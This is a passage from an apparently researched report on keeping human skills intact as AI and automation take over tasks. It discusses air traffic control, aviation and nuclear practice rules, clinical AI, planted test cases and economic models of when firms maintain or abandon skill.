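To apply the rule in the last step, the centre should check whether the confidence interval rules out an unacceptable loss. Suppose the tests are marked out of 100 and the centre decides that an average loss of 5 points would be unacceptable. After three months, 20 controllers with the assistant have lost an average of 2 points relative to the other group. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 8 points, and we treat the other group's average as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 5.7. The loss is not statistically significant, but a loss of more than 5 points is still possible, so the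 centre should hold. With 80 controllers and the same average, the interval would run from a loss of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.8. That loss is statistically significant, but small enough for the centre to expand. If the centre expanded only when it found no significant loss, it would wrongly expand in the first case and wrongly hold in the second.

Averages can also hide individuals. A controller who falls below the required standard needs more practice even if her group is doing well.

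If the tests show an unacceptable loss of skill, it would be safer for the centre to give controllers a refresher and then return the tasks to them, first in quiet traffic and later at busier times, than to simply switch the assistant off. AccComp withdrew its software all at once and left its accountants with work they could no longer do. An update that lets the assistant do more should count as a new step, even if the supplier regards it as the same product.

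### NASA's difficult third phase

NASA researchers simulated a four-phase introduction of tools for keeping aircraft apart. *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools* (Gomez, Martin and colleagues, 2013) reports how five radar controllers, all working or recently retired, coped. Each phase had a day of training followed by a day with six 40-minute runs.

In the first phase, which represented current practice, software detected conflicts and the controllers solved them. In the second, the software gave them more information and let them try out route changes on the screen. In the third, it also proposed solutions, which they could accept or reject. In the last, it solved most conflicts and the controllers dealt with exceptions. Traffic and the share of aircraft that could receive instructions as digital messages instead of by radio both increased with each phase.

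| Phase | Traffic compared with the first phase | Aircraft with digital messaging | Conflicts detected | Controllers' rating of their own awareness (−5 to 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Day | 1.0 | 0 per cent | 390 | 4.9 |
| Minimum | 1.2 | about 25 per cent | 486 | 7.0 |
| Moderate | 1.5 | about 50 per cent | 727 | 5.6 |
| Maximum | about 2.0 | 100 per cent | 720 | 10.9 |

Workload fell in the Minimum phase, rose almost to its original level in the Moderate phase, and dropped to its lowest in the Maximum phase, although the researchers had expected the work to feel easier with each phase. The controllers also found the Moderate phase significantly less acceptable than the other three.

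Safety followed a similar pattern. Aircraft came too close together 25 times in the study, 15 of them in the Moderate phase. Those 15 cases were 2.1 per cent of the conflicts detected in that phase, compared with 1.2 per cent in the Minimum phase. The Maximum phase had almost as many conflicts as the Moderate phase, but aircraft came too close far less often.

In the Moderate phase, the controllers called up the automatic solver for only 22 per cent of conflicts and rejected 54 per cent of its solutions, so they used its answer in roughly one conflict in ten. They didn't think the solver was inaccurate. Gomez and colleagues suggest that they kept working out solutions themselves and now had to monitor the software as well.

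The study can't show that the tools caused the trouble. Traffic was 25 per cent heavier in the Moderate phase than in the previous one, and controllers handled an even mix of aircraft with and without digital messaging. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order. The whole study took eight days, so it can't show whether skills last.

It is still a useful warning about staged deployment, because a middle step can be harder than the steps on either side. A centre might abandon automation that would have worked well later if it judged the plan by its third phase, or be unprepared for that phase if it looked only at the first two. If it changed either the traffic or the tools at each step, but not both, it could at least find out what had gone wrong.

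Gomez and colleagues suggest introducing the solver earlier, when traffic is 1.3 or 1.4 times today's level, so that controllers can get used to it before they need it. This agrees with the CODA controllers' request for training. They also suggest letting the software solve certain conflicts completely and leaving others to the controllers, instead of having both work on the same conflict. This could also help preserve practice, as long as the controllers' share includes some ordinary conflicts. If they get only the ones the software can't solve, they will be in the position Bainbridge described.

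In the Maximum phase, the software could fail with almost twice today's traffic in the sector, and even a controller in perfect practice might be unable to cope. The international federation of controllers' associations, IFATCA, has a policy that controllers who are responsible for decisions should always be able to manage their airspace safely when tools fail (*ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability*, 2025). The policy also calls for a risk assessment that takes account of airspace capacity, traffic complexity and backup systems. An employer that follows it would have to test how controllers perform without the software at the traffic levels it schedules. If nobody can pass, more practice will not help, and the employer needs to reduce traffic or provide a better backup.

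### Practice floors

A *practice floor* is a minimum amount of work that a person must do within a set period. Gan and Gan summarise two well-known examples, both US federal rules.

Under 10 CFR 55.53, licensed operators of nuclear reactors stay on active status only if they perform the job on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning. For requalification, 10 CFR 55.59 requires all licence holders to take an operating test every year and to practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

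Under 14 CFR 121.439, airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

The landing rule is easy to check, but pilots can meet it and still be rusty. The long-haul first officers whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested had averaged 2.4 landings in the past 30 days. At that rate they would make about seven in 90 days, more than twice the US minimum, yet long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. They worked for a European airline, so the US rule did not apply to them, and most long-haul pilots may still have been safe. The rule also does not cover navigating without the computer or diagnosing faulty instruments, the tasks Casner's pilots had the most trouble with.

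Counting shifts has a different weakness, since an operator can spend a 12-hour shift watching a plant on which nothing goes wrong. Such a shift keeps her familiar with the equipment and procedures but gives her little practice at taking over. The annual test and rehearsed emergencies are therefore an important part of the nuclear rules. The shift minimum makes sure she does the job regularly, the rehearsals cover events that ordinary shifts rarely include, and the test checks whether the two together have been enough.

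US authorities first tried encouraging airlines to preserve manual flying practice. In 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in manual handling errors, recommended that they include hand-flying in ordinary flights and in training. A joint government-industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year. A 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at manual flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

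Pilots may well have practised more after 2013, but the FAA had no way to know. Advice to practise is hard to evaluate unless someone counts how often people practise and tests their skill. The same is true of advice to make "moderate use" of an assistant like CODA, though its logs would make the counting easy.

The European Union's AI Act imposes more general duties. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, those whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties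 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage while an automated component is unavailable. A hospital could appoint a doctor who is fully competent when the tool arrives and, five years later, have no record of what she can still do without it. A more specific duty could resemble the nuclear rules, which set a minimum amount of recent work, require a regular test and give people who have fallen short a way to requalify.

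### Simulators

A simulator lets people practise handling failures that would be dangerous to cause on purpose. For example, an air traffic controller can practise taking back a dozen half-finished tasks from the automation in a full sector until she does it well.

Simulators can teach particular skills effectively. Gan and Gan cite 2011 work by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training. But they add that someone has to check, for each task, whether the exercises reproduce the range of cases people would meet in routine work.

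Training with puzzling instrument readings did not visibly help Casner's pilots, possibly because the range of practice was too narrow. A controller who always practises the same breakdown may similarly just memorise it. It would be better to vary which tasks are returned to her, how far the assistant has got with them, and how busy the sector is.

Simulator rules often specify hours. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in training over three years. That average of 16 hours a year could be ample for a procedure that fades slowly and far too little for one that fades within weeks, so the number of hours alone doesn't show whether the training is enough.

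### Planted cases

An organisation can mix planted cases, whose correct answers it already knows, into ordinary work. For example, a hospital could add old scans with confirmed tumours to a radiologist's queue. Such cases can test how well she reads scans without the tool, or test her automation bias if the tool is deliberately set to give wrong answers.

Ong and colleagues, a group of doctors and airline safety staff, suggest that hospitals also track how often clinicians agree with the AI. This figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a doctor who agrees 98 per cent of the time may be deferring to the tool, or both may be right that often. Planted cases distinguish the two explanations because the hospital already knows the correct answer.

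Regular testing against known standards is already possible in routine care. Ong and colleagues give the example of the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly benchmarks its image graders. They note that most clinicians have no such check after passing their specialist exams.

A hospital would need a fair number of planted cases to detect a change in one radiologist's skill. A radiologist who catches 90 per cent of tumours in the long run will miss four or more out of 20 about one time in eight by chance. A bad score on 20 cases therefore justifies further testing but doesn't prove that her skill has decayed. The hospital also has to remove every planted case before anyone acts on it.

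Planted cases are better for measuring skill than for preserving it. A few planted cases a month provide very little practice, although people who expect them may pay closer attention to the rest of their work.

### Working without the AI

The simplest way to preserve unaided skill is to have people sometimes work without automation. Ong and colleagues propose requiring clinicians to do a minimum amount of practice without AI and occasionally making the tool unavailable without warning. Their article is an opinion piece and does not test either proposal.

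*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports a survey of doctors who examine and treat the lungs with instruments passed through the airways. Of those who replied, 84 per cent saw a need for structured training sessions without AI, and 86 per cent considered simulation important for staying competent. These opinions do not show whether the sessions work.

The colonoscopy studies are more informative, because in two of them doctors alternated between working with and without a detection tool. Unaided detection fell at the Polish centres but not at the centre Okumura and colleagues studied. If the tool caused the Polish decline, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. But the decline may have had another cause, such as a change in the patients, in which case it doesn't show whether unaided work helps. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to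 do more or less unaided work.

Feedback on unaided sessions probably matters too. An endoscopist who has become used to waiting for the tool's marker may miss more growths without it, and nobody will tell her what she missed. The hospital could run the tool on a recording of the examination afterwards and show her any growths she missed. This would give her feedback on her own search, which she normally doesn't get because the marker appears first. This is only a suggestion, but a trial could easily compare unaided sessions with and without such a review.

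The timing of manual practice is a compromise between safety and realism. Pilots are encouraged to fly by hand when workload is low or the weather is good, according to Ong and colleagues. This protects passengers, but it doesn't give pilots practice in the difficult conditions in which a real failure may occur. A control centre could have the same problem if it scheduled unaided work only at night. It could start with night shifts, move on to moderately busy periods with a second controller ready to help, and keep the heaviest traffic for the simulator.

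Surprise breaks from automation need similar caution. They are a more realistic test than scheduled ones because people can't prepare. But if a tool helps doctors find cancers, switching it off without warning may harm the patient being examined. Starting with recorded cases is safer.

### Deciding before the AI does

People can also practise judgement while the AI remains available, by recording their own answer before they see its advice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites Keren and colleagues (2026) for this and three related measures: settings without AI, staged access to AI, and a minimum number of cases that a person must handle before getting access. It also reports that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

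Someone who records a judgement before seeing the AI's advice practises retrieving what she knows. The organisation also gets a record of her unaided decisions, which it can compare with the eventual outcomes. Unlike an unaided session, this method still lets the patient or customer benefit from the AI's advice.

People who are asked to give their own answer before seeing the AI's can easily skip that step. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with AI as either a first or a second opinion. Six failed to follow the instructions on at least one case, and all six were in the second-opinion group, whose members were supposed to give the AI their own answers. Some pasted in only the case description, even though the researchers collected a full transcript from everyone. In a busy clinic, with no researcher collecting transcripts,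 more people would probably do the same or type a token guess.

The method also covers only part of a job. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis practises diagnosis, but an endoscopist who records what she sees on a still image doesn't practise steering the camera. An air traffic controller with two aircraft converging has no time to write down her answer and compare it with the computer's.

### Earning access to the tool

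Trainees still have to acquire the skills that experienced staff need to preserve. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), a pilot study of software that writes doctors' notes, similarly recommends requiring trainee doctors to master writing notes themselves before they use the software, and then to edit every draft it produces. The concern is that trainees who don't write their own notes are no longer forced to decide what matters about a patient.

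The case for delaying a tool is stronger when it produces finished work than when it only points something out. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers learned less about a new library when an assistant could write the code for them. But in a small study by Orzeszko and colleagues, endoscopists who trained with a detection tool later did better on quality measures, so withholding the tool might have slowed them down.

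An organisation that delays trainees' access to automation should preferably require them to pass a test, not just complete a set number of cases, because one trainee may be competent after 50 cases and another still struggling after 100. A minimum number is useful mainly as a safeguard against passing the test by luck. Earning access does not maintain the skill, so trainees will later need one of the other measures.

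### Giving people work on purpose

An automated system that allocates work could also give people tasks it would otherwise do itself, solely to keep them in practice. This would reverse the usual rule of giving each task to whoever can do it fastest or best. It also has an advantage over a fixed AI-free day, because the system can choose a task that uses the person's least-used skill and assign it when they can handle it.

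CODA's switching rule does not account for recent practice, but adding a practice floor could fix this. Suppose a controller works 15 shifts a month with 12 rush-period handovers in each, for a total of 180, and her employer wants her to prepare at least 20 of them herself. The assistant would then leave her about one in nine. It could choose moments when the sector is busy but not at its limit and a colleague is free to help, and she could still pass the task back if traffic got worse.

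The supervisor should know when a task is for practice. Otherwise she may think the assistant has failed or that the task is too dangerous for it. If she passes back nearly every practice task, the assistant should not insist that she do them during a rush. It should report that she is below the minimum amount of practice, so that her employer can book simulator time for her. People who find a task difficult are probably the most likely to pass it back, and they are also the ones who need the practice.

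The system could give a trainee tasks slightly beyond what she can do, help her with the first few, and withdraw the help as she improves. Her supervisor could also ask her to explain each decision briefly, because a correct answer alone doesn't show whether she understood the problem.

The employer would have to choose a minimum number of handovers a month, such as 20, then continue the unaided tests and adjust the number based on the results. Nobody can work out the right number from first principles. If controllers who do 20 a month keep their scores and those who do 10 do not, the minimum should be somewhere between 10 and 20. If even 20 is too few, the employer can raise the minimum or decide that the assistant should not take any handovers during a rush.

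## What does preserving skill cost, and when is it worth it?

Each month that an employer has its controllers prepare 20 rush-period handovers by hand, the work may take longer, a few more handovers may go wrong, and the controllers have less attention for everything else. The employer avoids these problems if the assistant does all the handovers, but then there may be nobody who can do them well when the assistant stops working.

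How much practice is worthwhile depends on the resources it requires, how often the automation fails, and how much better a practised person does when it fails. None of the studies described so far measured all three for the same job. Economists have instead built mathematical models of the choice, which show how such factors interact but use assumed rather than measured values.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

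Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors, for example in changes to software, with the help of an automated checker. Evidence of an error comes from what an untrained person would notice, from the skill of the staff, and from the checker. The model adds these up to a total, E. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, the share of errors it detects is

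detection = Φ(√E − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Staff lose 15 per cent of their skill each period unless they practise or train. Practice reduces output, because the automation does the same work faster. The organisation knows this and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its long-run costs, including the harm from missed errors. The table compares a weaker and a stronger checker after a long spell without an outage.

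| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence an untrained person has | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Evidence from staff skill | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 16.00 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| Errors detected when an outage starts | 75.0 per cent | 21.5 per cent |

With the stronger checker, the organisation gives up routine practice entirely and keeps only a little training. This is rational because, under the formula, keeping the staff's full 5.12 units of skill would raise detection only from 99.3 to about 99.9 per cent while the checker works. With the weaker checker, letting skill fall from 5.12 to 0.48 would cut detection by about 34 percentage points, from 87 to about 53 per cent.

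The main remaining reason to keep the skill is the risk of an outage, which in this illustration has only a 3 per cent chance of starting in any period. Practice costs money in every period, so the organisation accepts poor performance at the start of a rare outage.

An organisation that can pass some of the harm from missed errors on to others keeps less skill than one that bears all of it. With a checker of middling quality, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50 per cent of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 23 per cent for one that bears only 30 per cent of the harm.

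The result depends on people and the checker being substitutes, meaning that more evidence from one makes evidence from the other less valuable. Some tools are more useful when experts use them, and improving one could give an organisation a reason to keep more skill. Gan and Gan also assume that staff skill helps while the checker is working. If it helped only during outages, a better checker would not by itself make it less valuable.

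### How often would the checker have to fail?

Gan and Gan do not calculate a break-even point, but their four detection figures are enough for a rough one. The stronger checker gains 12.5 percentage points while it works (99.3 − 86.8) and loses 53.5 points during an outage (75.0 − 21.5). If it is out for a share p of the time, the gains and losses balance when

12.5 × (1 − p) = 53.5 × p

which gives p = 12.5 / 66 ≈ 0.19. On these figures, the stronger checker finds more errors overall unless it is out for more than about 19 per cent of the time.

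Few organisations would keep paying for a service that was down almost one day in five, so using the stronger checker should usually result in fewer errors. However, a checker can also be running but unhelpful because the work now includes cases it was never validated for. This problem could easily last longer than a technical fault, and nobody may notice when it begins.

The 19 per cent figure is also biased against the stronger checker, because it assumes that detection stays at 21.5 per cent for the whole outage. In the model, staff start rebuilding their skill immediately, and detection rises to 36.2 per cent after one period, 62.6 per cent after five and 71.5 per cent after ten. By then, the organisation with the weaker checker is at 77.8 per cent.

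This recovery makes a large difference. Gan and Gan simulated long histories in which the checker was out for 20 per cent of the time, slightly above the rough break-even point. The organisation with the stronger checker missed 8.8 per cent of all errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the other, although during outages it missed more, 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. Using the average miss rates during outages instead of the rates at the start of an outage raises the break-even point to about 41 per cent. This estimate is also rough, because an organisation that expected so many outages would keep more skill.

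How much the recovery helps depends on how long a period is. If staff need a month to regain a useful amount of skill and the outage lasts an afternoon, they will work the whole outage at the skill level they had when it began.

### What the average leaves out

An average is the same whether the errors are spread over a year or all occur in one week. Suppose 100 errors arrive in every period. With the stronger checker, about one gets through in an ordinary period and about 78 in the first period of an outage. With the weaker checker, the figures are 13 and 25. If a software service can cope with 30 undetected faults at once but would collapse under 78, the stronger checker's better average would not prevent a collapse during an outage.

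The break-even calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. If an error missed during an outage does five times as much harm as one missed on an ordinary day, the break-even point falls from 19 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If it does ten times as much, the point falls to about 2.3 per cent. More frequent errors during outages would lower the point in the same way, which could happen when one software update both disables the checker and introduces new faults.

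An organisation can judge the stakes of a task by its *criticality*, meaning how bad the consequences of failure are, and its *reversibility*, meaning how far someone can undo them. Both properties come from a longer list in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). A clerk can correct a wrong database entry the next day, but a controller cannot undo a collision, so even a small risk of one may justify expensive practice.

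Average downtime also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. If the checker is out for 20 per cent of the time in a few long spells, an outage today is likely to continue tomorrow, so the organisation has more reason to start rebuilding skill. In the model, with a checker of middling quality, long spells raise the value of a first unit of skill during an outage from 2.46 to 4.38.

An organisation worried about the worst case can set a minimum standard instead of minimising its average cost. In Gan and Gan's illustration, requiring that at least half of all errors be detected whenever the checker is out raises costs with the stronger checker by about 15 per cent, from 0.70 to 0.81 per period. Costs with the weaker checker are 1.84. The organisation can keep most of the savings from better automation and still have a usable reserve of skill. It also doesn't have to estimate the chance of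 an outage, which is difficult when outages are rare.

Another option is to accept more false alarms while the checker is out. If staff flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, detection at the start of the outage rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without any extra skill. This works for software changes that can wait for a second look, but it is much less useful to a controller who has no time for false alarms.

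### Skill that has to last until help arrives

Recovery during an outage depends on how soon new training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's earlier example, an organisation that needed one unit of skill had to start with 1.372 units, because it lost 10 per cent each period while it waited for new training. The wait lasted four periods but included only three losses, because the organisation made its first decision of the outage with its full reserve. If the training arrived one period later, the organisation would have to start with 1 / 0.9⁴ = 1.524 units.

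Training that is already under way reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If courses booked before the outage add 0.1 units each period, they replace exactly what a staff of one unit loses, so starting with one unit is enough. Doing the work by hand during the outage may also maintain some skill. An organisation that stops training while the automation is working well will have no courses under way when an outage begins.

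### When workers can leave

Gan and Gan treat an organisation's skill as a single stock, but skill belongs to individual workers, who can take it to another employer. Singh and colleagues model how this affects a firm's willingness to keep its workers in practice.

In the model, an AI system's *capability* is how good its output is when it works, and its *reliability* is how often it works. The firm chooses each worker's *engagement*, which is how much of the work goes through her instead of the AI. The model covers workers who are less productive than the AI, so engaging them lowers output today. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the AI correctly completes 90 per cent of a standard task load and the worker would complete 30 per cent alone. Engaging her at half the maximum level cuts output from 90 to 75 per cent while the AI is working.

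Engaging her more means she gains skill, or at least loses less of it. With the learning and forgetting rates from the same example, the firm must engage her at 55 per cent of the maximum to keep her skill steady if the AI fails half the time, and at 92 per cent if it fails only 5 per cent of the time. Failures give her practice at working alone, so as they become rarer, the firm must deliberately provide more practice, even though it needs her less as a fallback.

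If workers cannot leave, the firm values their skill only for the occasions when the AI fails. It engages the least-skilled workers most, because they improve fastest and it pays them less for the skill they gain. The more reliable the firm expects the AI to become, the less it engages anyone. The AI's capability does not change how much the firm engages workers, because how well a working AI performs does not affect what a worker can do when it fails.

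If workers can leave and all firms pay the same market wage, a firm can attract people by offering work that builds their skills. The firm then shifts this work toward the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level, because it loses less output when they do the work themselves, and the extra skill is worth more to them in future wages. A radiology group might therefore give its unaided cases to its strongest readers to stop them leaving, while its weakest readers get hardly any practice. This helps recruitment but could leave the group with few people able to cope in an outage.

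When workers can leave, engagement can also peak at intermediate reliability. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most when the AI works often enough to learn from but fails often enough to give them practice working alone. They model this as the chance that the AI works multiplied by the chance that it fails, which is largest when both are one half. In the example they plot, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Most firms would not rely on a system that fails so often, but the same example implies that improving an already fairly reliable AI reduces engagement. The peak weakens or disappears if people learn only from the AI's output or only from its failures.

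Mobility doesn't always increase practice. If workers care little about the skill a job builds, the firm invests less than it would if they couldn't leave, because a rival may get the benefit. In another numerical example, one of two identical firms engages its workers fully and the other not at all. The firm that builds no skill earns more, 7.73 per worker compared with 7.47, because it can hire workers its rival has kept in practice. The AI in that example fails 72 per cent of the time in the first period, so the example shows only that such free-riding is possible. Where it happens, a practice floor that binds every employer would remove the free-rider's advantage.

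### The augmentation trap

In *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), the loss comes from everyday use of AI and doesn't require an outage. A decision-maker chooses how heavily a worker uses an AI tool. Using the tool raises output immediately but replaces practice, so the worker's skill slowly falls. In the model, a worker who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

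This example uses their equations and the values behind one of their graphs, for a tool that helps novices and experts equally. Suppose the best policy is for a fully skilled worker to use the tool for 12.5 per cent of her work. Her output immediately rises by about 11 per cent, then declines as her skill fades. It drops below its original level after about seven years and settles 1.6 per cent below it. A decision-maker who foresees this would still adopt the tool, because at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year the early gains outweigh the later losses.

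Caosun and Aral call this *steady-state loss*. A worker who chooses it for herself is making a reasonable trade-off. They use the term *augmentation trap* only when the worker is worse off over her career than she would have been without the AI. In their model, this can happen only if someone else decides how much she uses the tool, and that person plans over a shorter period than she does or ignores what her skill is worth to her outside the job.

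For example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26 per cent, while a worker planning ten more years would choose 14 per cent. Under the manager's policy, the worker's skill settles at 75 per cent of her potential instead of 86 per cent. The manager gets the early gain and leaves before most of the loss arrives. The worker may also benefit from the early gain, so a disagreement of this kind is a trap only when their horizons differ enough and the tool lowers output in the long run.

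The assumption that skill falls in proportion to AI use is probably too pessimistic for some jobs. Most of the long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study stayed within the licensing limits while making only three or four landings a month. But the model doesn't include outages, so it leaves out the value of skill as a fallback, which may be a supervisor's main reason to maintain it.

### Who bears the cost

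The person who decides how much practice to keep often doesn't bear the consequences of a bad decision. *The Augmentation Trap* describes a manager who gains at a worker's expense. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to whole organisations. A manager who cuts junior posts can see the saving in wages, but no account records the organisation's reduced ability to adapt later, so the cut looks right on the figures she has. The organisation would detect the loss only if it regularly assessed its staff's skill.

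Junior staff can lose the most. Tomašev and colleagues note that people in many fields build expertise by repeating small, well-defined tasks, which organisations are likely to give to AI first. Caosun and Aral show how a workforce could split if a tool helps weak workers much more than strong ones. Weak workers use it heavily, learn less and become more dependent on it, while strong workers hardly use it and keep improving. In one example, workers who start below about a third of their potential eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. Real workers are unlikely to divide so neatly, but a tool that narrows the gap between juniors and seniors in its first year could still widen it over a decade.

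The loss of skill may also harm future employers and customers. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts direct AI well because they developed their judgement by working without it, and that fewer people are now getting the experience needed to replace them. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since it can hope to hire experts trained elsewhere. The argument is a forecast, and it assumes people will not find other ways to develop that judgement.

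Preserving skill also places burdens on people who did not choose them. If a hospital switches off a detection tool so that doctors can practise, today's patients bear the risk for the benefit of future patients.

### When to let a skill go

Some skills are obsolete, and an organisation that preserves them wastes time it could spend on others. Under Caosun and Aral's economic test, full automation is better in the long run if the tool alone produces more than a worker at her full potential. They give data entry as an example. Their model doesn't include outages, however, so a skill that fails the test can still be worth keeping as a fallback.

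A skill is safe to drop if people won't need it to take over when the automation fails, to judge whether the automation is right, or to learn another skill they do need. Pilots might be able to stop practicing radio beacon navigation if their aircraft has other reliable ways to find its position, but they would still need to keep track of where the aircraft is and what should happen next. The accountants at AccComp still needed to understand how to calculate depreciation when the tax office had questions and when the firm withdrew the software, though they could easily have thought that doing it by hand was obsolete.

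Handing work to a tool also doesn't always weaken the skill behind it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It also cites Plato's complaint that writing would harm memory, although few people now think literacy has made us less capable. The calculator studies are encouraging evidence about tools people use while being taught, but much weaker evidence about workers who stop doing a task altogether and have no teacher to notice if their skills decline.

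Practising by hand also carries risk, which sometimes outweighs the benefit. In an invented example, a controller prepares 240 handovers a year by hand to stay in practice, which causes one extra error per 1,000 handovers, or 0.24 a year. Each time the assistant breaks down, she has 12 handovers to rescue. She gets 4 per cent of them wrong with practice and 10 per cent without it, so practice prevents 0.72 errors per breakdown. If all the errors are equally serious, practice on real traffic is worth the risk only if the assistant breaks down more than once every three years. If breakdowns are rarer, she should practise in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody. The risk is therefore often a good reason to move practice away from live work, but it justifies giving up the skill only if no safe form of practice preserves it.

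A second automated system may be a better fallback than a person because it doesn't lose skill through disuse and can take over at once. Gan and Gan accept that with a good enough second checker, an organisation may need little or no human reserve. But the two systems must rarely fail together. If each is out for 5 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are out for only 0.25 per cent of the time. If half of the first system's outages also disable the second, perhaps because they share a power supply or data, both are out for 2.5 per cent of the time, ten times as much. In Casner's simulator, the airspeed was wrong on every display at once, so the pilots could not find their real speed by comparing displays. The second system must also be able to handle the unusual cases that the first one can't, or the organisation will still need a person for them.

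As Bainbridge noted, a person may not need to take over if the system can stop safely. If an automated software checker fails, the organisation can often postpone the release until the checker is back, so nobody has to review the changes unaided. This works if stopping is safe, something reliably detects the failure in time, and the delay does little harm. A hospital can put off reading a routine scan until tomorrow, but not the scan of a patient who may be having a stroke. Air traffic control can stop more aircraft from entering a sector, but a controller still has to separate the ones already there.

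Someone also has to restart the system afterwards. If restarting it takes skill, as it did at Frank and Kluge's simulated waste-water plant, the organisation has to preserve that skill, even though it can let staff forget how to take over in an emergency.
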